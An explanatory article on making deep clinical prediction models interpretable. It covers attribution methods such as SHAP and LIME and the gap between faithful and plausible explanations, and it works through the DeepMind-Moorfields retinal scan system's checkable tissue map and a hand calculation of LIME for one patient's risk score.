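# Explaining Deep Networks Trained on Non-Imaging Clinical Data

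## Non-imaging clinical data and what it means to explain a prediction

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's data to produce a diagnosis, a risk or a forecast. Doctors have used simple models for decades, many of them point scores that a person can add up at the bedside. More recently, researchers have built prediction models from deep networks, which perform many successive calculations using parameters that a computer adjusts on past patients' records. Some of these networks use medical images, while others use non-imaging data such as laboratory values, diagnosis codes, doctors' notes and heart recordings. The non-imaging networks usually output a single number, so a clinician who wants to know what produced it needs a further explanation.

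Predictions need explaining because a person still makes the decision. In *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021) expect such systems to support clinicians rather than act alone in patient care, so someone must judge when to accept the advice and when to reject it.

### Four kinds of data

The simplest form of non-imaging clinical data is a row in a table. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a public heart disease dataset of 1,189 samples from five hospital systems, with 11 variables for each patient. A row might include an age of 58, the code 1 for male, a serum cholesterol of 240 mg/dl and a maximum heart rate of 132. The last column records whether the patient had coronary artery disease. Every column has a fixed meaning, which makes explanations easy to phrase. Some columns already contain interpretations.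 The resting heart tracing, for example, is recorded only as 0 for normal, 1 for one type of wave abnormality or 2 for a probable or definite thickening of the heart's main chamber, so a model receives none of the tracing's other details.

A hospital stay produces less regular data, in the form of a time-stamped sequence. For example, a patient might receive a diagnosis code for heart failure on Monday at 08:10, have a creatinine of 1.3 mg/dl at 09:00 and 2.1 on Wednesday at 06:30, and stop taking a diuretic at 11:00 that day. The entries come at uneven intervals, and one patient may have forty of them and another four thousand. Their order matters. Creatinine is a blood marker that rises when the kidneys fail, so a change from 1.3 to 2.1 is alarming, but a change from 2.1 to 1.3 is a recovery. The gaps between entries matter too, because staff tend to order tests when they are worried.

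Clinical data also include free-text notes, such as "Pt denies chest pain. SOB x3 days, worse lying flat. Hx CHF." This note contains the words "chest pain", but the patient denies having it. A model has to handle this kind of negation, abbreviations such as "SOB" (shortness of breath) and "Hx CHF" (history of congestive heart failure), and each writer's habits.

The last kind of data is a recorded signal, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. A ten-second ECG with twelve leads, each sampled 500 times a second, contains 60,000 voltages. Cardiologists can't interpret a single voltage on its own, so they read shapes and intervals, only some of which they have names for.

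### What a network does with them

All data must enter the network as numbers. Table values and voltages go in nearly unchanged, while each code or word gets its own list of numbers, which training adjusts along with the rest of the network. Each unit in the first layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes on the sum, commonly replacing a negative sum with zero. The next layer does the same to the outputs of the first, and the last layer converts its result to a value between 0 and 1. During training, the computer runs past patients' data through these layers, compares the output with what happened to each patient and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times.

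People can read the weights of a logistic regression, an older statistical model that adds up its weighted inputs once. If the weight on age is 0.04, each extra year adds 0.04 to the log-odds of disease (a rescaled probability), and it does so for every patient. Weights inside a network do not work like this, and a network with a single unit is enough to show why. Let *a* be the amount by which a patient's creatinine exceeds the normal limit. Let *b* be 1 if the record shows long-standing kidney disease and 0 if it does not. The network computes

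score = 3 × max(0, *a* − *b*)

The weight on *a* is 1 for every patient. Yet when *a* goes from 0 to 1, the score rises by 3 for a patient without known kidney disease and does not change for a patient with known disease. The weights are also not unique, since multiplying the two inner weights by ten and dividing the outer one by ten leaves every patient's score unchanged.

A clinical network stacks thousands of such units. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) describes outputs that come from millions of interacting parameters in ways that even the developers cannot fully trace. Anyone with the file can inspect each weight and redo the arithmetic, but people call a deep network a black box because there is no description of the calculation short enough for a person to use.

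### Scores, locations and maps

How much a clinician needs that description depends on the model's output. A risk score is a single number, such as a 23% chance of dying within thirty days. A localisation marks where a finding lies in an image, such as with a box around a lung nodule. A segmentation map labels every point of an image with a tissue or lesion type. The retinal scan system in the next section produces a segmentation map before making any diagnosis.

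A radiologist can look at the part of the scan inside a bounding box and disagree with the network. A segmentation map labels what is currently in thousands of small regions of the scan, and each label is overlaid on the region it describes. Neither output explains the network's reasons, but the radiologist can see whether a patch labelled as fluid is fluid, which is enough for many purposes.

A risk score cannot be checked this way because it predicts something that has not happened yet, and a forecast of 23% is compatible with either outcome for the patient. Developers can test the scores over a large group by counting whether about 23 in every 100 patients with that score die, but they can learn little from this count about whether the model is wrong about any one patient.

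Ankolekar opens with a system that flags a nodule on a lung scan, gives an 87% probability of malignancy, and produces a heat map of the image regions that weighed most in the result. The heat map looks as if it locates the disease, but it only marks the regions to which the score was sensitive. The radiologist still has no answer when the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer.

### Explaining after the fact

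A heat map of this sort is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a prediction that a separate method produces after training, without changing the model. The alternative is a transparent model, whose full calculation a person can read. Examples include short regressions, small decision trees, and additive models, which sum a separate curve for each variable. Padmanabhan and colleagues compare such models to clinical scoring systems. Jin and colleagues report the conventional view that transparent models often predict less well than deep networks, which is the main reason for using post-hoc explanations.

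Most post-hoc explanations of non-imaging data are attributions, which are lists of scores for how much each input contributed to one prediction. Jin and colleagues write a patient's inputs as x₁ to x_N and the matching scores, for a chosen output of the network, as R₁ to R_N. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, divides a prediction among the inputs using Shapley values. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10% and one patient's risk is 15%. SHAP assigns +2 percentage points to age, +4 to blood pressure and −1 to current medications, which add up to the five-point difference.

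"Contributed" can mean more than one thing. Take the one-unit network again and a patient with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, whose score is 3. A method called Gradient × Input multiplies each input by the rate at which the score changes with it, and gives creatinine 6 and known kidney disease −3. Perturbation methods remove an input and record how the score changes. Setting each input to zero in turn gives creatinine 3 and known disease −3. Both calculations are correct, but creatinine counts for twice as much as the diagnosis under Gradient × Input and for the same amount under perturbation.

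A local surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one near a single case, and the analyst interprets it in place of the complex model. LIME, the best-known method of this type, perturbs the case, runs the network on the perturbed versions and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. For the patient above, the ideal surrogate is 3*a* − 3*b*, which matches the network exactly as long as *a* is at least as large as *b*. For a patient with known kidney disease and normal creatinine, the surrogate gives −3 but the network gives 0. The explanation therefore depends heavily on which cases the analyst counts as near.

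### Faithful, plausible, stable

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of explanations that readers easily confuse. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a human expert, whether or not it is faithful.

A network that predicts death in hospital might be trained on records in which night staff ordered a lactate test only for patients who already looked very ill. Its score would then depend heavily on whether the test was ordered and hardly at all on the result. If the developers added a text generator trained on explanations that doctors wrote, it might produce "high risk because lactate is 4.2 and blood pressure is falling" for one patient. Most intensive care doctors would accept that sentence. But if changing the lactate to a normal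 1.0 and raising the blood pressure, with the order left in place, did not change the score, the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg use this kind of generator to show that an explanation can be plausible without any guarantee of being faithful. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when explanations have legal consequences.

Changing an input value and observing the score is only an indirect test of an explanation's faithfulness. Researchers rely on indirect tests because they don't know the network's true reasons and so can't compare an explanation with them. Each test depends on its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, reports that the results of such tests can vary with the task and the model, and that how to validate faithfulness remains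 an open problem. Jin and colleagues point out that any simple explanation of a truly complex model is bound to be unfaithful to some degree, so the useful comparison is how much each explanation leaves out.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when it is recomputed or when the case changes slightly. If a second run on the same patient and network gives a different list, the explanation method caused the difference, but if a slightly different patient gets a different list, the network may be the cause. In the one-unit example, with *b* = 1, moving *a* from 0.99 to 1.01 barely changes the score, but the rate at which the score responds to creatinine jumps from 0 to 3, so a faithful explanation has to jump too. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that SHAP explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary, the point at which a model's answer flips, and these are often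 the patients for whom a clinician most wants help. High stability doesn't prove that an explanation is good, since a method that gave every patient the same list would also be stable.

### What an explanation is for

How much each property matters depends on what somebody wants the explanation to do. In a hospital there are at least five separate jobs.

The first is checking one case. A clinician with a surprising score wants to know whether to act on it, and an attribution can help by pointing to an input worth verifying, such as a mistyped potassium value. This requires a faithful explanation of that single prediction, because a list that omits the mistyped value would lead the clinician to check the wrong inputs.

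Developers looking for faults in a model need explanations for many patients, including implausible explanations, which can reveal those faults. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays relied on hospital-specific artefacts in the images and not on the disease. An explanation method tuned to look sensible to doctors would tend to hide such a fault. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) similarly argues that most evaluations of the explanations language models write for their own answers reward plausibility, and that researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness.

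Justifying a decision to a patient is another distinct task. Ankolekar argues that patients need to know what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is in practical terms, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are, but rarely need an account of the algorithm. An attribution provides almost none of what they need. Explaining to persuade also carries a risk. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats justification and persuasion as a purpose separate from learning, teaching or assigning blame, and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

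Clinicians may also want an explanation to suggest an action, but this is where attributions mislead most easily, because they describe associations the model has learned. In the SHAP example above, current medications lowered the patient's predicted risk by one point. Stopping the drugs would not necessarily raise the patient's actual risk by a point, because the medication entry may stand in for something unrecorded, such as regular contact with a doctor. Advice on what to change needs causal evidence, which an explanation of a purely predictive model does not provide.

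The fifth job is meeting a legal duty. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Taylor Wessing reads the second group as including most AI medical devices. Article 86 of the same consolidated text gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that significantly affect them. This right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only Annex III systems, whose classification rules start in December 2027. It does not cover a device that is high-risk solely as a regulated product.

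The GDPR, an older European law on data protection, fills little of that gap. Its Article 22 concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Ankolekar notes that most clinical AI falls outside it because a clinician formally makes the decision. Neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation of a clinical prediction must contain.

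## A retinal scan system whose tissue map can be checked by eye

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) produces three-dimensional images of living tissue. It works like ultrasound but measures reflected near-infrared light, and it can resolve details of about five thousandths of a millimetre. Eye clinics use it to examine the macula, the part of the retina that provides sharp central vision. One scan covers a block of tissue 6 mm wide, 6 mm long and 2.3 mm deep, which the scanner in this example stores as 128 slices. A specialist can see the layers of the retina in cross-section on each slice, along with any fluid that has leaked into or under them.

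In 2018 the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London published a system that uses these scans to suggest how urgently a patient needs specialist care. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes the system's two networks. The first turns the scan into a segmentation map, and the second suggests a referral from the map alone. A clinician who doubts the referral can check the map against the scan for mistakes.

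### From scan to map to referral

The first network gives every point in the scan one of 15 labels. Twelve name a normal tissue or a lesion, such as fluid inside the retina, fluid beneath it, or one of three kinds of detachment in which the layer under the retina lifts away. The other three name image faults: a gap left by a blink, a reflection of anatomy outside the frame, and padding at the edge of a slice. Without these three labels, the network would have to label the gap left by a blink as some kind of tissue.

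To train this network, ophthalmologists outlined the tissues by hand on three to five slices from each of 877 scans. This took about as much work as outlining 21 scans completely but covered far more patients and diseases. The network receives nine neighbouring slices and learns to predict the labels for the middle one. It is a variant of the U-Net, which shrinks an image in steps to gather context and then enlarges it to label individual points.

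Some regions of a scan are ambiguous even to a specialist. De Fauw and colleagues therefore trained five copies of the network, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training scans. The five resulting tissue maps match where the image is clear but may differ in ambiguous regions, and a clinician can switch between them on screen.

The second network takes a map and returns probabilities for four referral options (urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation only) and for ten conditions. Urgent referral is for abnormal blood vessels growing from beneath the retina, which can quickly destroy sight. The team trained this network on maps of 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients, using diagnoses from hospital notes and specialists' review of the scans. Like the first network, it has five copies, so each scan yields 25 sets of probabilities, which the system averages.

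Each point enters the second network with one label, not a mixture such as 60% fluid and 40% retina. The network works at a lower resolution than the map on the clinician's screen, but otherwise the clinician can see everything it receives.

### Accuracy with and without the map

The team tested the system on 997 new patients. They took the correct referral from each patient's full clinical record, including what doctors learned after the first visit. The system suggested the wrong referral for 55 patients, an error rate of 5.5%. Four retina specialists and four optometrists from Moorfields judged the same scans. The two best specialists had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%, not significantly different from the system's, and the other six clinicians did significantly worse than the system. When the clinicians also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of the eight performed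 about as well as the system. The system never suggested observation only for a patient who needed urgent referral.

For these figures, De Fauw and colleagues excluded conditions with fewer than ten cases. They also excluded scans with severe artefacts, because a clinic would normally repeat them.

To find out whether the map reduced accuracy, the team also trained a network to go straight from the raw scan to a referral. It had almost the same architecture as the second network and used the same 14,884 cases. Its error rate was also 5.5%, so adding a map that people can check did not measurably reduce accuracy. The map did require more labour, since the direct network needed no hand-drawn outlines.

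### What happened on a new scanner

The advantage of the map became clear when the team changed scanners. They had trained the system on scans from a Topcon machine. When they gave it scans taken of 116 patients with a Heidelberg Spectralis, whose images have higher contrast, the error rate rose to 46.6%.

The cause was visible in the maps, where the first network had labeled some unfamiliar-looking structures as extra layers of retina. Its five copies also produced very different maps. Anyone who knows the anatomy of the eye could see that the maps were wrong, because they showed eyes that could not exist. The second network worked from these maps, so there was no reason yet to suspect its ability to recognize disease.

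Specialists outlined tissues on 152 scans from the new machine, and the team retrained the first network on scans from both machines. They left the second network unchanged, so they needed no new scans with referral labels. The system then made 4 errors in 116 patients, or 3.4%, while five retina specialists with access to the patients' notes made between 2 and 4 errors each. The system's accuracy had clearly recovered, but the test was too small to show that it did better on the new scanner than on the old one.

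A smaller test on a third machine, a Zeiss Cirrus, gave a weaker result. On 61 scans the original system had an error rate of 16.4%, and retraining the first network with six hand-outlined scans reduced it to 9.8%. That is still well above 5.5%, so this kind of retraining may need more than a few scans.

De Fauw and colleagues reported results for the direct network only on the original scanner, so their study doesn't show whether it would have failed as badly on the Spectralis. If it had, the developers would have had wrong referrals and no map to help them find the cause.

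### The two-stage design since 2018

The Moorfields-DeepMind system did less well in a later trial in British high-street optometry practices. *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system could process scans from only 204 of 396 participants. Among those 204, it recommended referral for 96% of the patients who needed it, but correctly advised against referral for only 20% of those who did not. The 95% confidence interval for the 20% figure runs from 8% to 37% because few patients did not need referral. For urgent referrals, the system identified 74% of the patients who needed one and correctly ruled out 90% of the others.

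A longer report on the same trial, *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (2025), helps to explain the unnecessary referrals. The human assessors considered each patient's history and preferences as well as the scan, while the system had only the scan. When the researchers instead judged the system by its own preset referral rules, every referral it recommended was correct. They added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it suggests that many of the unnecessary referrals came from applying fixed rules to real signs of disease, and that a perfect tissue map would not have prevented them.

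Other researchers have kept the map and replaced the second network with something simpler. De Fauw and colleagues had already done this for two of their ten conditions, which they detected from the volume of the relevant tissue on the map. Hogg, Talks and colleagues (2025), in *Dual site external validation of artificial intelligence-enabled treatment monitoring*, took this approach with patients receiving eye injections for neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal vessels leak fluid under the retina. Doctors set the interval between injections largely by checking whether the fluid has increased. Hogg and colleagues used a segmentation system from the Moorfields collaboration to measure the fluid at two consecutive visits. They classed the disease as active if fluid inside the retina had increased by more than 0.001 mm³ or fluid beneath it by more than 0.002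 mm³.

The researchers tested the rule on 521 pairs of visits in Newcastle and at Moorfields, with an independent reading centre's judgement as the reference. When the rule classed the disease as stable, it was right 95.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the clinics' decisions. When it classed the disease as active, it was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 41.5%. The comparison may be unfair to the doctors, because many of the clinics' decisions had to be inferred from changes in the treatment interval, which doctors may alter for other reasons. The researchers also trained two statistical models on the measured volumes, and neither beat the rule on both measures. A clinician can redo the rule's whole calculation with two subtractions, so this second stage is a transparent model.

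Commercial products also use segmentation to measure disease. *AI-Based OCT Assessment of Anatomic Response During the Loading Phase* used Discovery, a product with European CE marking, to measure fluid and retinal thickness before and after a first course of injections. *AI-assisted analysis of early fluid dynamics following aflibercept 8 mg* used another product, Fluid Monitor, to track fluid volumes after treatment with aflibercept. In both studies, the software supplied measurements for researchers to interpret.

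### Why a map is easier to interpret than a score

The retinal map is easy to check because it has three properties that a score for the risk of death within 30 days lacks.

Clinicians can check the tissue map by eye partly because it shares the scan's coordinates. If the map shows a patch of fluid on slice 80, the clinician can look at the same place on slice 80 of the scan. A mortality score of 23% does not correspond to any place in the patient's record. An attribution can link part of the score to an entry, for instance by assigning four percentage points to Wednesday's creatinine of 2.1. The clinician can confirm that the creatinine was 2.1, but nothing in the record shows whether four points is the right amount.

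A specialist can also judge the map as soon as it is produced, rejecting one patch and accepting the rest. A full map from the original scanner contains about 29 million labelled points, all describing the eye at the moment of the scan. In some regions, though, the image doesn't contain enough information to determine what the tissue is. A mortality score is a single number about an outcome nobody knows yet, so a doctor who thinks 23% is too high has no specific part to correct.

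Developers could give a mortality model a first stage that lists present conditions, such as kidney injury or infection, for a doctor to confirm. The doctor still couldn't check the forecast built on that list at the time it was made. De Fauw's referral suggestions partly share this problem, since the team needed later records to establish which referrals were correct.

The third property is that many errors in a map are visible. The extra retinal layers on the new scanner are the clearest example. De Fauw and colleagues describe another case, in which cloudiness in the eye weakened part of the signal and some of the five maps showed a hole in the macula that was not there. A clinician who saw the poor image beneath the supposed hole could dismiss it as an error.

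In the study by Hogg and colleagues, an ophthalmologist reviewed the 57 cases in which their rule was wrong and the clinic had been right. In 18 of the 37 Newcastle cases, all with poor images, the map placed fluid where it immediately looked anatomically wrong. None of the 20 Moorfields cases had such an obvious error. Most of those occurred because the system assigned different amounts of fluid to swollen retina at the two visits, which made the volume appear to change. A quick look at the map would have exposed fewer than a third of the 57 errors.

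Better segmentation could even make the remaining errors harder to see. *SD-RetinaNet* (2025) builds anatomical constraints into a network that segments retinal layers and lesions together, to make it more reliable around lesions. Such a network should produce fewer anatomically impossible maps, but the mistakes it does make are more likely to look like normal maps.

Errors in a mortality score are much harder to notice. In the earlier example, a network's score depends on whether staff ordered a lactate test. If a second hospital installs that network but orders lactate for everyone on admission, many scores will be too high, but a mistaken 23% looks the same as a correct one. Staff might notice that the average score seems high for their patients. Otherwise they would have to wait 30 days and compare the scores with the number of deaths. Even then, they would know that something was wrong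 but have no equivalent of the extra retinal layers to help them find it.

An intermediate map also helps developers trace an error through the system. *Evidence-Guided Selection of Retinal Vessel Segmentation Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that segments the blood vessels in a retinal image, calculates features such as their diameter, and passes those features to a classifier. The researchers can follow a mistake in the vessel outline to a wrong measurement and then to a wrong classification. They compare this system with RETFound, a large network trained on unlabelled retinal images, which condenses each image into a list of numbers. It is a strong reference for accuracy, but its list has no separate entry for the vessels, so the researchers can't isolate the effect of a segmentation error in RETFound.

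### What the map does not explain

De Fauw and colleagues describe an 84-year-old man with geographic atrophy, a gradual loss of tissue that called for routine referral. The system correctly detected the atrophy but recommended urgent referral because it also flagged possible abnormal vessels. The map showed bright material beneath the retina, which can be a sign that such vessels grew there in the past. A clinician can see that material and guess that it led to the recommendation, but the map does not show how much the material affected the second network's output.

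To find out, a developer could relabel the material as ordinary retina, run the second network again and see whether the recommendation changed. This would be a post-hoc explanation, with the usual problems of faithfulness, but it would be easier to understand than the same experiment on raw pixels because the developer would be removing something with a medical name. *Interpretable Retinal Disease Prediction Using Biology-Informed Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (2025) applies a similar approach to diabetic eye disease. Its first stage turns an image into a network of vessel segments and other retinal structures. A standard attribution method then scores those structures, so the result can point to an abnormal vessel. The paper credits the gain in interpretability to the representation rather than the attribution method.

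The first network, a U-Net, is also a black box, as Tjoa and Guan (2019) point out in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They warn that a segmented patch can seem obviously interpretable even when the algorithm relied on the background. In De Fauw's system, the second network can use only what the map contains, but the first network's label for a point can depend on any part of the slices it receives. A specialist can confirm that a patch is fluid without knowing how the network recognised it. This is enough to check one patient's map, but it gives little assurance that the network will correctly label scans from other patients or a different scanner.

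The map may also leave out information a diagnosis needs. De Fauw and colleagues note that it allows only one label per point and cannot record a continuous quantity such as the degree of inflammation. They suggest that richer maps could help with other parts of the retina, such as the nerve fibre layer, and with diseases such as glaucoma. Some of the missing information is not in the scan. When their eight clinicians also received the retinal photograph and notes, they improved most on conditions that call for routine referral, including geographic atrophy.

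A map is useful as a check only if somebody examines it, and a busy clinician may not go through 128 slices and five versions of each. De Fauw and colleagues measured the accuracy of the system and of the clinicians separately, but did not test whether seeing the map helped clinicians catch more of the system's mistakes.

### A heatmap is not a segmentation

Many image classifiers take an image, such as a chest X-ray, and return only a probability for each disease, without a map. Developers often add a heatmap like the one in Ankolekar's lung nodule example, which is easy to mistake for a segmentation. When a segmentation colours the lower left lung, it labels the tissue there as diseased, and a radiologist can check that label. The same colouring in a heatmap indicates only that the area influenced the classifier, which could be because of disease or because of a marker that one hospital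 places in that corner of its films.

Localisation can cause the same confusion. A network trained on radiologists' boxes to locate nodules predicts where a nodule is in the patient, whereas a box that an analyst draws around the brightest part of a heatmap describes only the classifier's behaviour.

LIME can produce heatmaps of this kind. It perturbs an image by hiding different combinations of patches, and the heatmap highlights the patches with the largest positive weights in the fitted linear model.

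*SHAMSUL* (Alam, Hollmén and colleagues, 2023) compared such heatmaps with outlines that radiologists had drawn on a public set of 234 chest X-rays. The study converted each heatmap into a definite region, then divided the area it shared with the radiologists' outline by the total area they covered together. Scores range from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for an exact match. LIME's average score was highest for oedema (fluid in the lungs), at 0.225. If the two regions are the same size, that means they share a little over a third of their area. The average was lowest for lung lesions, at 0, but only one X-ray in the set had a lesion. None of the other three explanation methods did much better, with best averages between 0.178 and 0.301.

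This measure penalizes small findings heavily, because an error of a few pixels can remove most of the overlap. Alam and colleagues therefore also counted how often the heatmap's most representative point fell anywhere inside the radiologists' outline. The table shows these hit rates and the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy here means the chance that the classifier scores an X-ray with the finding higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

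| Finding | X-rays with the finding | Classifier accuracy | LIME hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 68 | 0.80 | 31.1% |
| Tubes, pacemakers and other devices | 107 | 0.89 | 27.1% |
| Air around the lung | 8 | 0.68 | 24.5% |
| Oedema | 45 | 0.87 | 15.6% |
| Lung opacity | 126 | 0.87 | 8.9% |
| Partly collapsed lung | 80 | 0.53 | 2.5% |
| Fluid around the lung | 67 | 0.91 | 1.5% |

The classifier was very good at detecting fluid around the lung, yet LIME's point fell inside the radiologists' outline in only about one of the 67 X-rays. A user who judged the classifier by its heatmaps would have badly underestimated it on this finding. In one X-ray with lung opacity (a hazy area where something other than air fills the lung), LIME highlighted the patient's left shoulder and an artefact lying over it. After inspecting examples, Alam and colleagues still considered LIME's heatmaps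 the most medically meaningful of the four methods, but no radiologist took part in that assessment.

Despite these results, LIME may have described the classifier correctly. If the classifier relied on the artefact at the shoulder, the heatmap was faithful and exposed a fault that the developers would want to fix. But the classifier may instead have used the lung, and LIME may have failed to show this. Comparing a heatmap with a radiologist's outline measures only the heatmap's plausibility, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities. By contrast, a segmentation map that labels a shoulder as diseased lung is unambiguously wrong.

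## One patient's risk score explained with LIME, step by step

For tabular data such as laboratory values, LIME changes the values rather than hiding patches as it does for images. It generates several thousand artificial patients who match the real one on some variables but not others. With two variables, the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and it shows what a clinician can conclude from the resulting weights.

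### The quantity LIME minimises

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain the predictions of any classifier. They wanted explanations that a person could take in and that matched the model's behaviour for cases near the one in question. A longer explanation can match the model better but is harder to read, so LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises the sum of two penalties:

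L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the network. L measures how badly the surrogate imitates the network near the patient, and Ω measures how complicated the surrogate is. For L, Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared error, added up over all the artificial patients:

L = Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

Each artificial patient appears in two forms. The network receives *z*, the full set of values, and the surrogate receives *z*′, a row of zeros and ones recording which features of the real patient are still present. The closeness weight π(*z*) makes errors on similar patients count for more:

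π(*z*) = exp(−*D*² / σ²)

*D* is the distance between the artificial patient and the real one, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. With a large σ, distant patients count almost as much as near ones.

Ribeiro and colleagues use a linear surrogate and a complexity penalty that is zero for up to *K* inputs and infinite for more. Finding the best *K* inputs exactly would take too long, so they choose them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then fit the weights by least squares.

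### From a table row to a list

Suppose a network gives an emergency patient a 60% risk of dying within 30 days. The patient's lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen, is 4.2 mmol/l, and their systolic blood pressure is 88 mmHg. The network uses only these two variables, which keeps the arithmetic short.

LIME first cuts each variable into ranges. By default it uses quartiles, so a quarter of the training patients fall into each range. Suppose the top quarter of lactates lies above 2.4 and the bottom quarter of pressures lies at or below 104. The surrogate then has two inputs. The first is 1 if lactate is above 2.4, the second is 1 if pressure is at or below 104, and each is 0 otherwise.

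Next, LIME draws the artificial patients, 5,000 by default according to its documentation. For each variable, separately from the others, it picks one of the four ranges at random and then a value within that range. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), the value comes from a bell curve cut off at the edges of the range, with a centre and spread taken from the training data. LIME then runs the network on every artificial patient and records the risks.

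The closeness weights depend only on how many variables have left the real patient's ranges. If *m* of *d* variables have moved, the code, of which Hugging Face's *lime tabular* is a copy, computes

weight = exp(−*m* / (2 × width²)), with width = 0.75 × √*d*

The extra 2 is a small difference from the formula in the original paper. Each moved variable multiplies the weight by the same factor, *w*, which is about 0.64 with two variables and the default width.

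Finally, LIME fits the surrogate, using at most ten inputs unless the user changes the limit. If the limit is six or fewer, LIME adds inputs one at a time; otherwise, it fits all the inputs and keeps those with the largest weights. The final fit is a ridge regression, which is least squares with the weights pulled slightly towards zero. Garreau and von Luxburg found that this pull makes practically no difference with 5,000 artificial patients and a reasonable width.

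### The arithmetic for the invented patient

Suppose the network gives a risk of 0.60 when both variables are in the patient's ranges, 0.20 when only one is, and 0.10 when neither is. Suppose also that the four possible combinations are equally common among the artificial patients. The last column of the table shows the surrogate's predictions when all four are weighted equally (*w* = 1).

| Lactate above 2.4 | Pressure at or below 104 | Weight | Network's risk | Surrogate's risk at *w* = 1 |
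|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.60 | 0.525 |
| No | Yes | *w* | 0.20 | 0.275 |
| Yes | No | *w* | 0.20 | 0.275 |
| No | No | *w*² | 0.10 | 0.025 |

In this balanced set-up, the lactate coefficient is the weighted average risk with lactate in range minus the weighted average risk with lactate out of range:

(0.60 + 0.20*w*) / (1 + *w*) − (0.20 + 0.10*w*) / (1 + *w*) = (0.40 + 0.10*w*) / (1 + *w*)

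At *w* = 1, the lactate coefficient is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. Pressure has the same coefficient because the two variables are symmetric in this example. The full surrogate is 0.025, plus 0.25 if lactate is high, plus 0.25 if pressure is low. The clinician sees only a short bar chart, with +0.25 beside "lactate > 2.4" and +0.25 beside "pressure ≤ 104".

For the patient whose score it explains, this surrogate gives a risk of 0.525, while the network gives 0.60. They differ because the effect of one variable depends on the other, which is called an interaction. Moving lactate out of range lowers the network's risk by 0.40 if pressure is low but by only 0.10 if it is not. The surrogate adds one fixed number for each variable, so its number for lactate falls between these two effects, and its risk differs from the network's by 0.075 for all four kinds of patient.

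Real quartiles make the mismatch larger. For each variable, an artificial patient has a one in four chance of staying in the real patient's range, so values outside that range are three times as common as values inside it. If the network's four outputs stay the same, the default settings give coefficients of about 0.20 each, and the surrogate predicts a risk of 0.47 for the patient.

### What a clinician can conclude from the list

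The list indicates that, among artificial patients weighted by closeness to this one, the network gives higher risks when lactate is above 2.4 and when pressure is at or below 104. It is also good evidence that the network uses both variables, because Garreau and von Luxburg proved that an input the model doesn't use gets a coefficient of zero, apart from noise from the random draws.

This makes LIME useful for finding when a model relies on inputs that should not matter. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a dataset in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model trained on it could look accurate while relying on the number, and a LIME explanation would list the number. In one of their own examples, a classifier distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting",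 which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

The list does not give a rule for other patients. For a patient with normal lactate and low blood pressure, the low pressure raises the network's predicted risk by 0.10, from 0.10 to 0.20. A clinician who applied the first patient's 0.25 to this one would overstate the effect by a factor of 2.5.

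The 2.4 in "lactate > 2.4" is where the top quarter of lactate values in the training data begins. LIME calculated it before querying the network, so the label doesn't mean that the network treats 2.4 as a danger level. The label would be the same whether the network's predicted risk climbed steadily from 1.0 or jumped at 4.0. At a hospital with sicker patients, the top quarter might start at 3.1, and the label would then change even for the same network.

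The list also doesn't show the interaction. A second network whose risks were exactly those in the last column of the table would have no interaction, yet at *w* = 1 LIME would produce the same two coefficients for both networks. A doctor deciding how worried to be about a high lactate in a patient with normal pressure would want to know which network the hospital was using. Whether treating either variable would help the patient is a separate, causal question.

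### Results for simple models

Garreau and von Luxburg studied how tabular LIME explains models that people already understand, reasoning that if it fails on those, it can hardly be trusted on a deep network. They derived a formula for the coefficients that LIME approaches as the number of artificial patients grows. With fewer artificial patients, the coefficients vary from run to run, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling of these patients as a source of uncertainty in LIME explanations.

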